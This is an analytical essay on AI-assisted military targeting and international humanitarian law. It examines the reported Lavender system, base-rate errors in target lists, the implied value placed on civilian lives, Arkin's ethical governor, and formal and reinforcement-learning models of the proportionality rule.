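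Both sides therefore accept that Lavender exists and that intelligence staff use it to combine information about suspected fighters. They disagree about whether it predicts membership and how carefully people check the results. Both accounts of the checking could be true, since a directive can require independent verification while an officer in a hurry spends only 20 seconds on it.

The ratings, the sampling exercise, the review time and the casualty limits remain unconfirmed. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the sources were anonymous and their accounts unverified. The Guardian's report relied on the same officers, so it is not independent confirmation. But the officers were describing their own work, several of them gave compatible details, and the military has not published the records that could prove them wrong. Their accounts are credible enough to take seriously as a description of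 how such a system could work, but they cannot establish how often officers did what they described.

### Why a fighter is hard to label

A learning system needs examples labelled with the right answer. People can label photographs of cats by looking at them, but nobody can see whether someone belongs to a clandestine armed group. Intelligence staff instead use a *proxy*, something they can record that tends to go with membership, such as a name on a captured payroll or an analyst's earlier conclusion.

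Choosing a proxy is especially difficult for Hamas because it has also governed Gaza, employing police, clerks and rescue workers as well as fighters. Working for such a government does not in general make someone a lawful target. One of Abraham's sources said that the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, the software would have learned to flag people like rescue workers, and a better learning algorithm would have flagged more of them.

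The meaning of the evidence can also change during a war. Frequent changes of address might suggest that a person is hiding before the fighting starts, but ordinary families also move because of bombing and evacuation orders. A system that gave weight to changes of address could then raise the scores of a large part of the population, even if its code stayed the same.

Errors of this kind seldom come to light, unlike an air defence crew's failure to intercept a missile. When an army kills a man it wrongly believes to be a fighter, he cannot dispute the classification, and his death stays recorded as a success unless somebody investigates. The reported check on Lavender's accuracy has a similar weakness. If the staff who confirmed the sample relied on the same kinds of intelligence that had produced the scores, their 90 per cent figure measures how often two readings of that intelligence agreed,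 which could be a good deal higher than the share of people who really were fighters.

Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) tried to infer which of three strategies a simulated force was following in 36 battles. They could check their inferences because they had assigned the strategies themselves, whereas no one has an equivalent record for Gaza.

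Past targeting also affects later data. Analysts watch a marked man more closely and so notice his relatives and colleagues, whose contact with him then counts against them. If the army records everyone it kills from the list as a confirmed fighter, and engineers train the next version on those records, civilians listed by mistake become examples of fighters. There is no public evidence that Israel retrained Lavender in this way. The risk is standard for any system whose decisions produce its training data, and it is worse here because people who are wrongly marked are unlikely to be able to appeal.

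### How a small error rate fills a list

Even with perfect labels, a system that looks for a rare kind of person in a large population will also flag many people who are not of that kind. Suppose a territory has one million inhabitants, including 20,000 fighters. A classifier (software that sorts people into categories) flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 1 per cent of the civilians.

- It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 fighters.
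- It also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 civilians.
- The list therefore has 27,800 names, and 35 per cent of them are civilians.

There are 49 civilians for every fighter, so the 1 per cent of civilians this classifier wrongly flags are a large number of people. An official could truthfully say that it catches 90 per cent of fighters, clears 99 per cent of civilians and is right about 98.8 per cent of the population. But an officer deciding whether to bomb someone on the list needs to know the chance that this person is a fighter, which is only 65 per cent.

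Lavender's reported 90 per cent could mean two things. If it means that nine in ten people on the list were fighters, then a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 who were not. If it means that the system caught nine in ten fighters, we cannot tell from it how many civilians were on the list. The figure reportedly came from sampling the system's output, which suggests the first meaning. To reach 90 per cent in that sense, the classifier in the example would have to cut its error rate among civilians from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

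The list also becomes less accurate as the war goes on. If only 10,000 fighters remain among the million, the same classifier flags 9,000 of them and 9,900 civilians, so most of the people on the list are civilians. An army that measured the list's accuracy at the start of a campaign would have to measure it again to discover the decline.

Checking that each target is male removes only some of the wrongly flagged civilians. Suppose all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women. The check removes 4,900 women and leaves 4,900 civilian men, who make up 21 per cent of the shorter list. If the classifier has already learned that fighters are male, most of the civilians it wrongly flags will be men, and the check will catch even fewer mistakes.

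### The weight nobody stated

In the drone example, engineers chose a weight *w* for each civilian death. An army that uses a suspicion score and a casualty limit has not chosen such a weight, but we can infer something from those two numbers about the weight it implicitly places on each death.

Let *p* be the lowest probability of being a fighter at which the army will attack someone, and let *L* be the number of bystanders it will accept killing. Count the death of one fighter as worth 1. The worst strike that the rules allow has a target who only just reaches *p* and exactly *L* expected bystander deaths. The target may also be a civilian, with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected number of civilian deaths is *L* + 1 − *p*. The strike is worth

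*p* − *w*(*L* + 1 − *p*)

If the army considers even this strike worth making, the value cannot be negative, and *w* can be at most *p* / (*L* + 1 − *p*). Turned upside down, this gives the number of civilian deaths the rules accept for each fighter killed, at the limit of what they allow:

| Lowest probability of being a fighter | No bystanders allowed | 5 allowed | 15 allowed | 20 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
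| 90% | 0.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 22.3 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 7.6 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 41.0 |

With a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike and a minimum probability of 50 per cent that the target is a fighter, a civilian's life counts for at most one thirty-first of a fighter's death. At that minimum probability, half of the strikes kill no fighter, so two strikes could kill 30 bystanders and one wrongly marked civilian for each fighter, about twice the ratio in the written limit. A casualty estimate leaves this out because it includes only the bystanders, and the wrongly marked civilian is counted as military advantage instead of incidental harm.

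The Israeli army reportedly accepted up to 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander and 15 to 20 in a strike on a junior fighter. If it gave civilians the same weight in every strike and required 90 per cent confidence each time, these limits imply that it valued killing one commander as much as killing five to seven junior fighters. The limits alone cannot show whether the army valued commanders that highly or gave civilians less weight in strikes on commanders. Inferring such values from real strike decisions is even harder.

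These figures show what the two rules together permit, but not what any officer believed. The IDF maintains that it assesses proportionality in its strikes. A rating of 90 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance that the person is a fighter. The casualty limits are what restrain an officer in a hurry, even if, as a defender of them could argue, most strikes fall well below them.

The law does not clearly allow a fixed cut-off for certainty. Additional Protocol I presumes a person to be a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is required. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe that lawyers tend to discuss the required certainty as a single threshold, and offer a framework for thinking about it more carefully. A score with a cut-off builds that single threshold into the software, which applies it equally to a man alone in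 a field and a man in a crowded apartment block.

It may also leave the choice to the wrong people. Commanders and lawyers argue over the casualty limit, while a technical team may be able to change the score threshold in an afternoon. In the table, lowering the required probability from 90 to 50 per cent with a limit of 15 has the same effect as keeping it at 90 and raising the limit to nearly 28. The lower threshold could pass for a software setting, whereas a general who ordered the higher limit would expect questions.

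Demand for more targets can also lower the threshold. Abraham's sources said that the number of people on Lavender's list rose and fell with the definition of a Hamas operative, and an intelligence officer quoted by Ynet recalled constant pressure for more targets. If commanders want a longer list and there is no new intelligence, staff can lengthen it only by adding people with lower scores. An order for more targets then reduces the weight given to civilian life, even if the casualty limit stays the same.

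## Writing the law as constraints

Explicit legal tests could keep an army from valuing civilian life less when its commanders want more targets, because software that blocks every strike failing the tests would do so however many targets they wanted. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype of such software with two colleagues in 2009. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) proposes a design that follows the treaty rules more closely but has not been built.

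### The ethical governor

Arkin named his ethical governor after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software chooses lethal force, the governor allows, changes or blocks the action.

Each rule is stored as a short record that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation, gives its origin, and shows whether it is active on the current mission. The record also contains a plain-English description, so the operator can see why the robot held fire, and a logical condition for the software to test. Prohibitions from the laws of war are kept in a long-term store, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Rules of engagement are kept in a short-term store for the current mission, so a new order does not require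 retraining the robot.

A proposed strike has to pass four checks:

1. The robot's perception software must have identified the target with at least a minimum certainty, which someone sets before the mission.
2. No active prohibition may apply.
3. At least one obligation must apply, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds fire even if no law forbids the attack.
4. The expected damage must be acceptable. The governor takes the most effective weapon, searches for the release position that does the least damage, and looks up that damage in a table.

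The table gives the highest acceptable damage for five levels of military necessity. A level 1 target justifies no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. Arkin's team described these entries as purely hypothetical. The level 5 entry cannot be right as law, because "high" is the top category and so no amount of harm would be excessive. But the order of the checks is sound. The governor applies the prohibitions before it weighs damage against military value, so a target's value cannot outweigh them, whereas under a reward function it could.

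### A cemetery and a taxi

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. To give the governor attacks to stop, they had the drone's other software order one on every enemy it identified.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where its orders allowed attacks. The governor blocked the strike under a prohibition protecting cultural property. The rule's plain-English text prohibits attacks on cultural property, but its logical condition is met whenever an identified target is near a cultural landmark. As coded, the rule would protect a tank parked beside a museum, however small the weapon. This makes the coded rule more restrictive than its text, but another programmer's version might be more permissive.

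In another scenario, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. The necessity level was 2. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, and chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

This may not have been the least harmful option. In the team's invented weapons data, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of neutralising a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet. The algorithm tries a weaker weapon only if it finds no acceptable position for the stronger one, so it would not have evaluated the missile. Although a commander might reasonably reject a weapon that fails four times in five, the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon as well as where to aim it, and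 the software did not compare the two weapons.

Both scenarios also gave the governor correct information about what was on the ground. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the advantage of a constraint is the mathematical certainty that the forbidden state will never occur, provided the system can satisfy the constraint. But the constraint would not have protected the passengers if the drone's camera had misidentified the taxi as an army vehicle. Arkin's team acknowledged assuming accurate identification, which they expected to become possible eventually.

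### Soldiers under stress

Arkin claimed only that robots might obey the law better than soldiers do, not that they would obey it perfectly. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can hold fire until the target is confirmed, since the army can replace it. Robots do not take revenge for a dead friend. People under stress also tend to read new information as confirming what they already expect, and Arkin thought engineers could build software without this bias.

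It is fairer to judge autonomous weapons against real soldiers than against perfection. Trabucco and Heller (2022) make the same comparison in *Beyond the Ban*, in a debate where scholars they call "techno-pessimists" insist that these weapons will never be able to comply with IHL.

Arkin's argument is strongest for crimes that soldiers commit out of fear or rage. It is weaker for honest mistakes about the target, which caused most collateral damage incidents, according to the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction. It also applies better to infantry than to the drone in his demonstration, because a drone's human pilot already sits far from danger and can wait.

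Even a machine that stays calm has to understand the rules. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) argues that following abstract rules is far more demanding than people may realise, because the rules are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. A rule's meaning can easily change, as in the cemetery rule, where an attack *on* a landmark became an attack *near* one.

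### Six stages and two values

Zurek and colleagues thought that Arkin's work concentrated on moral rules more than legal ones, and that it offered no way to connect the rules to software that learns from data. They started from NATO's targeting procedure, which already includes legal tests, and reduced it to six stages:

1. Goal analysis: the commander studies the objectives that higher command has set. No legal test applies yet, but these goals determine what will count as a military advantage.
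2. Target analysis: staff identify possible targets and check that they are military ones. They also apply the precautions rule for choosing between targets of similar value.
3. Capability analysis: staff compare weapons and ways of delivering them. They apply the proportionality rule, look for ways to minimise harm, and exclude illegal weapons.
4. Capability assignment: the commander matches a weapon to the target, and staff repeat the tests in more detail.
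5. Execution: the tests continue during the operation, and the attack must stop if a change invalidates the earlier conclusions.
6. Assessment: staff examine the effects, record any violations and establish who was responsible.

The model turns this procedure into software modules that list the available strikes, discard those aimed at unlawful targets, predict what the others would do, score the results, and apply the legal tests to the scores. Zurek and colleagues call the scores values, and two are central. The military advantage score can combine narrower values, such as ground gained. The civilian score covers civilians' lives, health, possessions and infrastructure, and falls as the harm to them rises. Because a strike's results are uncertain, the software multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products.

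It leaves out results too unlikely to count as a reasonable chance, and the choice of cut-off can matter a great deal. Suppose a bomb has a 1 per cent chance of setting off hidden explosives and killing 300 people. That possibility adds three expected deaths, but a cut-off of 2 per cent would remove it from the calculation.

### Four strikes and three tests

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an earlier version of the model, wrote the main tests as simple comparisons. If MA is a strike's expected military advantage and IH its expected incidental harm, the tests are:

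- **Precautions:** if two targets offer a similar MA, choose the one with the lower IH.
- **Proportionality:** a strike is lawful only if IH / MA ≤ *p*, where *p* is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage.
- **Minimisation:** choose the strike with the lowest IH / MA.

Suppose an army has four ways to disrupt the enemy's communications. The invented figures for each measure advantage in points and harm in expected civilian deaths. *p* is 0.1, or one death for every ten points of advantage.

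| Strike | MA | IH | IH / MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Command post, by day | 60 | 9 | 0.15 |
| B. Command post, at night | 50 | 3 | 0.06 |
| C. Relay station, large bomb | 50 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| D. Relay station, small bomb | 40 | 1 | 0.025 |

The precautions test compares B and C, which offer the same advantage, and removes B. The proportionality test removes A because its ratio is above *p*. The minimisation test then selects D over C. The army therefore attacks the relay station with the small bomb, which is expected to kill one civilian.

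A commander could object to the last step, since choosing D gives up ten points of advantage to reduce expected deaths by one and a half. Kwik and colleagues say that the law lets a commander reject a measure that sacrifices too much advantage and choose a more reasonable balance. But their formula always selects the lowest ratio and has no separate term for feasibility.

The 2023 paper rewrites the tests using the civilian score, which makes two of them worse. The precautions test now compares only strikes whose advantages are exactly equal, so it would not remove B if C were worth 49.9 points.

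The inequality in the proportionality test is printed backwards, so a strike passes if its advantage is *no greater than* *p* times its civilian score. If two strikes would each kill one civilian, they have the same civilian score, and the one with a trivial advantage can pass while the one that would win a battle fails. This is almost certainly a slip, because the accompanying text states the rule correctly. The error also supports the use of explicit rules, since any careful reader can find it, whereas the same error inside a neural network would be much harder to see.

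### Harmless strikes and trivial gains

The ratio also works badly when the harm is very small. Suppose the army has two more options, each worth one point. Strike E destroys an empty guard hut and endangers nobody. Strike F destroys a parked motorcycle and has a 2 per cent chance of killing a passer-by.

E has a ratio of zero, so it passes the proportionality test whatever the value of *p*. This is correct, because an attack that is not expected to harm any civilians cannot cause excessive harm to them. But zero is also the lowest possible ratio, so the minimisation test ranks the hut above the relay station. It would rank an attack that destroyed an enemy headquarters without endangering anyone as equal to the attack on the hut. In the 2023 version, the civilian score is inversely proportional to harm, so the score for a harmless strike is undefined.

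Kwik and colleagues avoid this by letting the software skip both tests where no incidental harm arises, as in a purely military environment. This is sensible far from civilians but risky in a city, where an estimate of zero harm may only mean that nobody has seen the civilians. With the information the general had before the 2017 strike in West Mosul, the software might have skipped both tests.

F has a ratio of 0.02, which also passes the proportionality test and beats D. The ratio makes a 2 per cent risk of one death for one point equivalent to 20 deaths for 1,000 points. The treaty contains no rule that the same rate of exchange applies at every scale.

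The 2023 model deals with trivial gains by letting the commander set a minimum score for each value. A minimum of 30 points for military advantage removes E and F. The commander can also set a minimum civilian score, which would work much like a casualty cut-off value.

The formulas apply each test to the full list of strikes and then require a strike to pass every test. D fails the minimisation test because F has a lower ratio, and F fails the commander's minimum, so no strike is left. Zurek and colleagues take an empty list to mean that no attack can both meet the commander's goals and comply with IHL, yet D does both. Applying the commander's minimum first would solve the problem.

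### Where the hard judgements go

Engineers could easily repair all of these faults. The main objection to the model is that its inputs require the hardest judgements. Someone has to decide that the command post is worth 60 points and that *p* is 0.1, and Zurek and colleagues supply no values for either. It is also unclear whether experienced people would agree on *p*.

The result depends on the scores as well as the threshold. If a targeting officer raises the value of the command post from 60 points to 90, the ratio for strike A falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the strike becomes lawful under the model, even though *p* and the legal rules are unchanged. The software would apply its test correctly and keep a clear record of it, but the result would have changed only because the officer's score was optimistic.

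Zurek and colleagues accept much of this. They say the main difficulty is scoring harm and advantage, not balancing the scores. Some comparisons are easy, since every commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten. It is much harder to say whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. They reply that the law does not expect human commanders to explain such weights in detail either, only to judge reasonably.

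They suggest that either a commander could supply the scores or software could calculate them, using a formula that people have written or examples that people have scored. They argue that human judgement still indirectly influences the scores when software calculates them, but leave open whether this amounts to human control. If the software were trained on scored examples, the explicit legal tests would depend on a learned model for their most contentious inputs.

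They nevertheless base their case for a hybrid system on this division of labour. Learned software can recognise objects and predict the effects of a strike, while explicit rules apply the law, so that investigators at the assessment stage can see why an attack went ahead. Because the two parts also need different checks, Kwik and colleagues propose measuring the learned part's accuracy statistically and verifying the legal tests formally. A commander can also delegate only some of the modules, such as the one that minimises harm, and keep the proportionality judgement.

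*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a formal model. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced a related model that weighs incidental harm against military advantage, for use in decision-support systems. Experiments can show whether software applies a formula correctly, but not whether the values in the formula are right, such as 60 points for a command post.

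The ICRC (2026) objects on principle, saying that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to "machine processes". Zurek and colleagues agree that the commander remains responsible, and add that he must know how reliable the system is and roughly how it will behave. The disagreement is therefore about whether a commander who understands the model and chooses to use it has already made the legal judgement, or has only judged the software. It is plausible that he has made the legal judgement for one strike on a relay station whose surroundings he knows, but much less plausible for a weapon that will spend hours over a city choosing among targets he has never seen.

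### Limits that people set before the mission

Another approach is to leave the weighing to people and have the software enforce the limits they set. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a version developed at the Naval Postgraduate School and the defence contractor Raytheon. People write a mission as a series of goals, with instructions for what the robot should do if it succeeds, if it fails, or if it detects that continuing would break a constraint. A constraint can require the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force. Before the mission starts, software checks whether any way of following the plan would break a constraint.

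Brutzman and colleagues prefer this to rewards because a system that maximises a reward may put the mission ahead of ethical behaviour. Their method needs no value for *p*, but it assumes that the robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint. The plan simply records which constraints each robot can recognise. If that record is wrong, the robot can break a constraint even though the logical proof is valid. The method also assumes that the people who wrote the plan have already settled any conflicts between ethical priorities. They must therefore foresee the difficult cases or make sure that the robot can reach a commander when such a case arises.

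Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a much broader system of limits. They would register AI agents, including autonomous weapons, under identified people or organisations and check their actions against machine-readable legal instruments while the agents operate. In the military version, the mission plan would be one of these instruments. They list empirical validation as an open question.

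## Writing proportionality as a reward

Explicit rules and mission plans require somebody to work out the hard cases in advance. Reinforcement learning seems to avoid this, because engineers only have to reward good answers and the software learns how to produce them. Clara Maathuis's *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026) applies this method to the proportionality rule.

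### Fifty-four situations and two answers

Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, describes an attack by four features. Civilian injury, civilian deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible states. The software labels each state "proportional" or "disproportional", and gains 10 points if the label matches an expert rule or loses 10 if it does not.

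Her method, Q-learning, keeps a table of the estimated reward for each answer in each state. The software usually gives the answer with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random so that it keeps trying both. After each answer, it moves that answer's estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state.

Maathuis trained two versions. The first counted only physical injury. The second also counted psychological harm, learned more slowly and gave more random answers. Rewards levelled off after about 100 rounds of training in the first and about 200 in the second. Both then matched the rule in all 54 states.

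The task was much easier than that figure suggests. Each round earned around 50 points at a maximum of 10 per answer, so it must have contained at least five questions. Over the 1,000 rounds of the first version, each state therefore came up at least about 90 times. Maathuis tested the software on the same 54 states. If she had held one back from training, its row in the table would have contained two zeros, and the software would have had no basis for choosing between the two answers, because nothing in the table records that high deaths are worse than medium deaths.

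Reinforcement learning is also meant for problems in which an action changes what happens next, as a pilot's turn changes the fight a second later. Here the computer draws each state at random, whatever the software answered before. The study still counts future rewards, multiplying them by 0.9 for each step of delay, but they cannot affect which answer is better. If the questions never end and the software answers every later question correctly, its future rewards are worth 90 points whatever it answers now. A right answer now is worth 10 + 90 = 100 points and a wrong one −10 + 90 = 80. The 20-point gap is the same as it would be if future rewards did not count.

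The software has learned a table of 54 existing answers. All the legal judgement is in the expert rule, which the paper does not print. The rule makes 20 states disproportional in the first version and 22 in the second, so whoever wrote it decided that psychological harm should make at least two more combinations disproportional. This is a contested point of law. Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), thinks the treaty could cover psychological harm, since it mentions health separately from injury, but that states have good reason to hesitate because such harm is difficult to forecast. The software learned both versions perfectly, which does not help settle the question. There are 2⁵⁴ ways to fill in the answers, about 18 quadrillion, and the same training should reproduce any of them, including one that approves every attack with high deaths and low advantage.

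A companion paper, Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, tested two other learning methods on the 54 states. PPO, which adjusts the probability of each answer in small steps, again scored 100 per cent in both versions. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, scored only about 44 per cent in the first and 41 per cent in the second. If the rules were the same as before, software that always answered "proportional" would have scored 63 and 59 per cent.

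Maathuis blames SARSA's poor accuracy on limited exploration and on the errors that build up when it bases one estimate on another. That might explain the accuracy, but the paper also reports that SARSA's reward in the first version settled at +48 a round. Software that is right 44 per cent of the time loses 1.2 points per answer on average, so it cannot earn +48 if it meets all the states equally often. Either one of the figures is wrong or the training and the test differed in a way the paper does not describe. In any case, SARSA and Q-learning differ only in how they estimate the value of the next answer, which has no bearing on the current one. The gap between 44 and 100 per cent is therefore evidence about tuning or coding, not about proportionality.

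Maathuis acknowledges that the software may have overfitted, or memorised its training cases. She proposes moving on to neural networks and to noisy or incomplete information. That would be a real test if she also withheld some states from training and asked experts who had not written the rule to judge them. An advantage of such a small table is that a military lawyer could read all of it in a few minutes and object to particular answers, though the lawyer could do the same with the expert rule, which requires no training.

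### A price on civilian harm

A reward that did the weighing itself would look more like this:

*r* = *M* − λ*H*

*M* is the military advantage, *H* is the expected civilian harm, and λ (lambda) is the number of points the designers deduct for each unit of harm. The drone example had the same form, with *w* in place of λ.

Winter defends this kind of arithmetic on legal grounds, arguing that proportionality is a utilitarian rule. Engineers can therefore, on his view, build on the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's proposal to judge actions by adding up the pleasures and subtracting the pains. To put *M* and *H* in the same unit, Winter suggests counting military advantage in lives saved and injuries prevented. Officials, lawyers and officers would set the values before anyone deployed the weapon, away from danger and confusion. States could even agree to give harm a heavier weight than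 the law demands.

That last idea is attractive, since a λ that states had published and debated would be better than an unstated weight. But quantification only moves the subjective judgement to the people who set λ beforehand, whereas Winter claims that it replaces an individual's judgement with something more objective. As a precedent for pricing lives, he cites the US Department of Transportation, which valued a "statistical life" at $9.6 million in 2016. Officials use that figure to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many lives a bridge is worth, which depends on what both armies would have done with it.

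Winter also treats an attack as proportionate whenever the gain exceeds the harm. The treaty prohibits "excessive" harm but does not set the threshold at the break-even point, so the choice of λ also has to reflect where harm becomes excessive.

As a test of whether an attack is allowed, the formula adds nothing to the ratio that Kwik, Zurek and van Engers used. *M* − λ*H* is zero or more exactly when *H*/*M* is no greater than 1/λ. The two approaches can disagree, however, when software has to choose between attacks that both pass. Suppose λ is 3 and there are two options:

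| Attack | *M* | *H* | Net reward, *M* − 3*H* | Advantage per unit of harm, *M*/*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Y | 20 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The net reward selects Y and the ratio selects X. Y offers ten more points of advantage than X for three more expected deaths, or about 3.3 points per death. Y has the higher net reward because λ subtracts 3 points per death, which is less than that gain. If the designers had set λ at 3.5, X would have had the higher net reward, 6.5 to 6.

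### What Article 57 requires

Neither formula matches Article 57, the treaty's article on precautions. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how the law applies to cyber warfare, points out that the article's duty to minimise harm applies whether or not the harm would be excessive.

The article does not require a commander to maximise a difference or a ratio. If X and Y are attacks on different targets, the duty to choose the less dangerous one applies only where the advantages are similar, and 10 is not similar to 20. If they are two ways of attacking the same target, the question is whether X is a feasible way to reduce the harm, given that it sacrifices half the advantage. According to the ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, what counts as feasible is still controversial in many cases and may depend on the target's importance and urgency. A commander could lawfully choose X. He could probably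 choose Y too, if four deaths are not excessive for that target and no feasible change to the plan would reduce them.

The reward function does worse when two targets really do offer similar advantage. Suppose a third target offers 19 points of advantage at 3.7 expected deaths. Its net reward is 7.9, so the software still selects Y, which scores 8. Most people would call 19 and 20 similar, and the commander would then have to choose the target that endangers fewer civilians. The software selects Y because its extra point of advantage adds 1 to the reward, while its additional 0.3 expected deaths subtract only 0.9 at λ = 3. A higher λ would correct this case, but the same problem would arise with two targets whose expected deaths were closer still.

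Software that maximises *r* will also attack whenever an option scores above zero, because holding fire scores zero. The proportionality rule forbids some attacks but does not require any, and commanders often hold back from lawful ones. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a meeting at which several experts thought that policies stricter than the law might protect civilians more effectively than the law alone. Others pointed out that a government can change its policy, while the rule stays binding. Designers who wanted a stricter policy could raise λ or reward the software for holding fire, but they would have to know that the formula favours attacking by default.

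### Penalties and prohibitions

*H* covers only incidental harm from attacks on military targets, so the formula doesn't stop the software from attacking civilians on purpose if somebody has scored the result as a military gain. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty *K* for any attack on a protected person or building.

Suppose *K* is 1,000 and the protected building is a working hospital. The software will bomb it if the advantage exceeds 1,000 points plus the penalty for the patients' deaths. Capping the advantage of any single attack at 100 points would block this direct trade, but a learning system maximises its total reward over a whole run. If destroying the hospital opened the way to twenty later attacks worth 100 points each, the gain could still exceed the combined penalty. A larger *K* raises the advantage needed for the software to bomb the hospital, but does not rule out the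 attack.

If *K* is infinite, no gain can outweigh the penalty, but no amount of care can reduce it either. The software multiplies the penalty by the probability of a mistake, and one millionth of infinity is still infinity. Sensors can never establish with complete certainty that a lorry belongs to the enemy, so every strike on a lorry scores minus infinity. The software therefore cannot rank a strike with a one in a million chance of error above one with an even chance. Engineers who wanted a usable weapon would have to round small probabilities down to zero. The threshold they chose would then determine how much risk civilians had to bear, perhaps without anyone realising that they had made that decision.

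The law forbids every deliberate attack on civilians, but a commander who did everything feasible to verify a target and was still mistaken has not necessarily broken it. A single penalty for hitting a civilian, whatever its size, cannot represent both rules because it would be the same for a deliberate attack and a mistake.

Machine-learning researchers face a milder version of this problem outside war. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should not use fixed penalties for requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable. One of their reasons is that in some optimization problems, no fixed penalty leads to the best solution that meets the requirement.

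Attacks X and Y show why. Suppose there is also a middle option with an advantage of 12 and two expected deaths, and the commander wants the greatest advantage available for no more than two expected deaths, which is the middle option. The net reward ranks it above X only if λ is below 2, and above Y only if λ is above 4, so no value of λ selects it. As λ rises, the software switches from Y, which breaks the limit, to X, which gives up advantage available within the limit. Maximizing advantage subject to *H* ≤ 2 selects the middle option.

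Ramirez and colleagues also tested the two approaches on a small classifier, requiring it to assign one category an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried twenty fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of that target. They then tried a method that adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when the average is below 70 per cent and lowering it when the average is above. This reached the target at 15 of 20 settings. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked, so the experiment mainly shows that constraints are easier to tune.

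Their point about accountability matters more for weapons. Anyone with access can check whether the system stays within a stated limit, and an engineer who relaxes that limit has to change the stated requirement. But lowering a penalty, like lowering the threshold for a suspicion score, can look like routine tuning.

### Ten attacks and one average

Anyone setting a limit also has to specify what it applies to. In the classifier test, only the average had to reach 70 per cent, so a single prediction could fall far below that.

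Suppose an army tells its software to gain as much advantage as possible while keeping expected deaths to an average of three per attack. Nine out of ten possible attacks endanger nobody. The tenth would destroy a supply truck, worth 10 points, in a crowded market, and would be expected to kill 30 people. The average over all ten is exactly three, so the software carries out the tenth attack. The limit on the average lets the nine harmless attacks offset the 30 deaths in the market. Under the plain net reward with λ = 3, the software would have rejected this attack, because it scores 10 − 3 × 30 = −80.

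The law does not let an attacker offset excessive harm in one attack with restraint in others. As Gillard explains in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018), the rule weighs the harm expected from a specific attack against the advantage expected from that same attack. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged a single attack this way in the Galić case, when it considered the shelling of a football tournament in the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja. The ICRC report quotes the majority's finding that a significant number of soldiers were present, but that an attack on a crowd of about 200, many of them children, would clearly be expected to cause excessive harm.

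Harm from separate attacks also does not generally accumulate until it becomes excessive. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, judges of the same tribunal suggested that a series of attacks, each in a legal grey area, might become unlawful because of their combined harm. Gillard finds little support for this. She thinks repeated high harm instead raises the question whether the attacker is taking the precautions that Article 57 requires.

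The exception is the "attack as a whole", where the advantage of one strike depends on the others. Gillard judges such strikes together, so the software should use totals for the group, although each target must still be military.

She also insists that the advantage and the harm be measured over the same group of strikes, which a program could easily get wrong. Suppose five strikes together open an air route worth 100 points, with four expected deaths each. At λ = 3 the whole operation scores 100 − 60 = 40. If the software gives each strike the full 100 points and subtracts only for that strike's own deaths, each scores 88. It would then accept a single strike with 30 expected deaths, which would score 100 − 90 = 10. Winter favours a broad view of advantage but says that states must take an equally broad view of harm, and calls their reluctance to do so "simply perverse".

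### Limits on each attack

The natural reply to the market example is to apply the limit to each attack separately. The software first removes protected targets, then removes any attack whose *H* exceeds *M*/λ, and then compares the rest. An advantage of 10 points allows at most 3.3 expected deaths, so the software rejects the attack on the market, however little harm the other nine do.

If the limit is a fixed number of deaths, a planner can evade it by dividing an attack into parts. A ceiling of five forbids a raid with 12 expected deaths but allows three strikes with four each. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as one attack. Gillard's test is whether the advantage of each strike depends on the others, and applying it requires an understanding of the military plan that the software may not have.

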